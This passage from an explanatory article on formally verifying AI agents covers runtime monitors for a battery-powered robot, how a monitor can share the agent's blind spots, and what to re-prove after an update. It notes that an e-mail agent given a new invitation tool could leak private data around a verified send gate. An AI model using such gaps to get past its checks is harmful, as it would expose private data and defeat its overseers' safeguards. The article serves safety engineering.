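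These reasons don't mean that the critics are right about world models, but the change moves the programme to an area where their objection is weaker, because engineers can describe software much more exactly than a city or a human body. There is also a precedent in an earlier US defence programme, where Ammann reports that verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

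The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The May 2026 plan still listed demonstrations on important real systems as a goal, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

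### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor can check some assumptions while the agent runs by comparing sensor readings with what the model allows. The robot's monitor, for example, could raise an alarm whenever a step uses more than one unit of charge.

Suppose the robot is on its way out, 30 steps from the charger with 70 units of charge, and its next step uses two units instead of one. The monitor then sends it home from 31 steps away with 68 units left. Even if every step back uses two units, the robot needs only 62. But if the first two-unit step takes the robot from 40 to 41 steps away and leaves it with 58 units, the return could use 82, so the alarm comes too late. If no earlier step used extra charge, the alarm guarantees a safe return only when it comes within 33 steps of the charger.

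The slope beside the charger is worse because the robot travels down it on the way out, so the monitor detects nothing unusual until the last step home. The robot would also need a reserve of charge, and an engineer would have to prove that the reserve is large enough wherever an alarm could occur. Ammann describes such systems, in which engineers verify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together.

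A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the agent. If both read the distance from the same wheel counter, neither will detect that the wheels have slipped. A separate signal from the charger would help. For the e-mail agent, a monitor could search files labelled "public" for salary figures, but it would miss some wrongly labelled files.

Fisher and colleagues mention research on monitors that detect when the assumptions behind a model-checking result fail. The example in that research was simpler than any real autonomous system.

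### What to prove again after an update

An approved agent rarely stays the same for long. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that a safety claim state the version, the conditions and the length of time for which somebody tested it. An update may then affect only part of the evidence:

| What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A rule of the robot | Whether the new rule preserves the invariant |
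| The weights of a neural policy | Every query that includes the network |
| The language model in the e-mail agent | How well the agent works, but not the proof about the gate |
| The e-mail agent's tools | Whether a new tool can send data without passing the gate |
| The interpreter, compiler or chip | Whether the verified program still behaves in the same way |
| The building | Whether the environment model still allows everything that can happen |
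| The verification tool, after someone finds a bug | Every proof that may have depended on the bug |

For example, the e-mail agent might get a tool that sends calendar invitations. If an invitation can contain text and go to people outside the company, the agent can leak private data without ever using SEND. The old proof is still valid, but only for the old set of tools.

Fisher and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes replay an old proof on a new version of a system and do new work only where the proof fails. Suppose the designer wants a larger reserve and changes OUT's condition from b > d + 1 to b > d + 5. The new rule preserves b ≥ d, so the replay succeeds. But HOME still applies only when b ≤ d + 1, so the robot drives out to (52, 48), where no rule applies, and stops. It still counts as safe because its battery is not empty, so the designer also needs to check again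 that the robot can finish its trips.

Aviation regulators set similar conditions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires an analysis of the effects of any change to the hardware or software that runs a network, and earlier approval does not automatically carry over. The FAA's first approvals will cover only models that do not change after deployment, so they will exclude agents that keep learning as they work.
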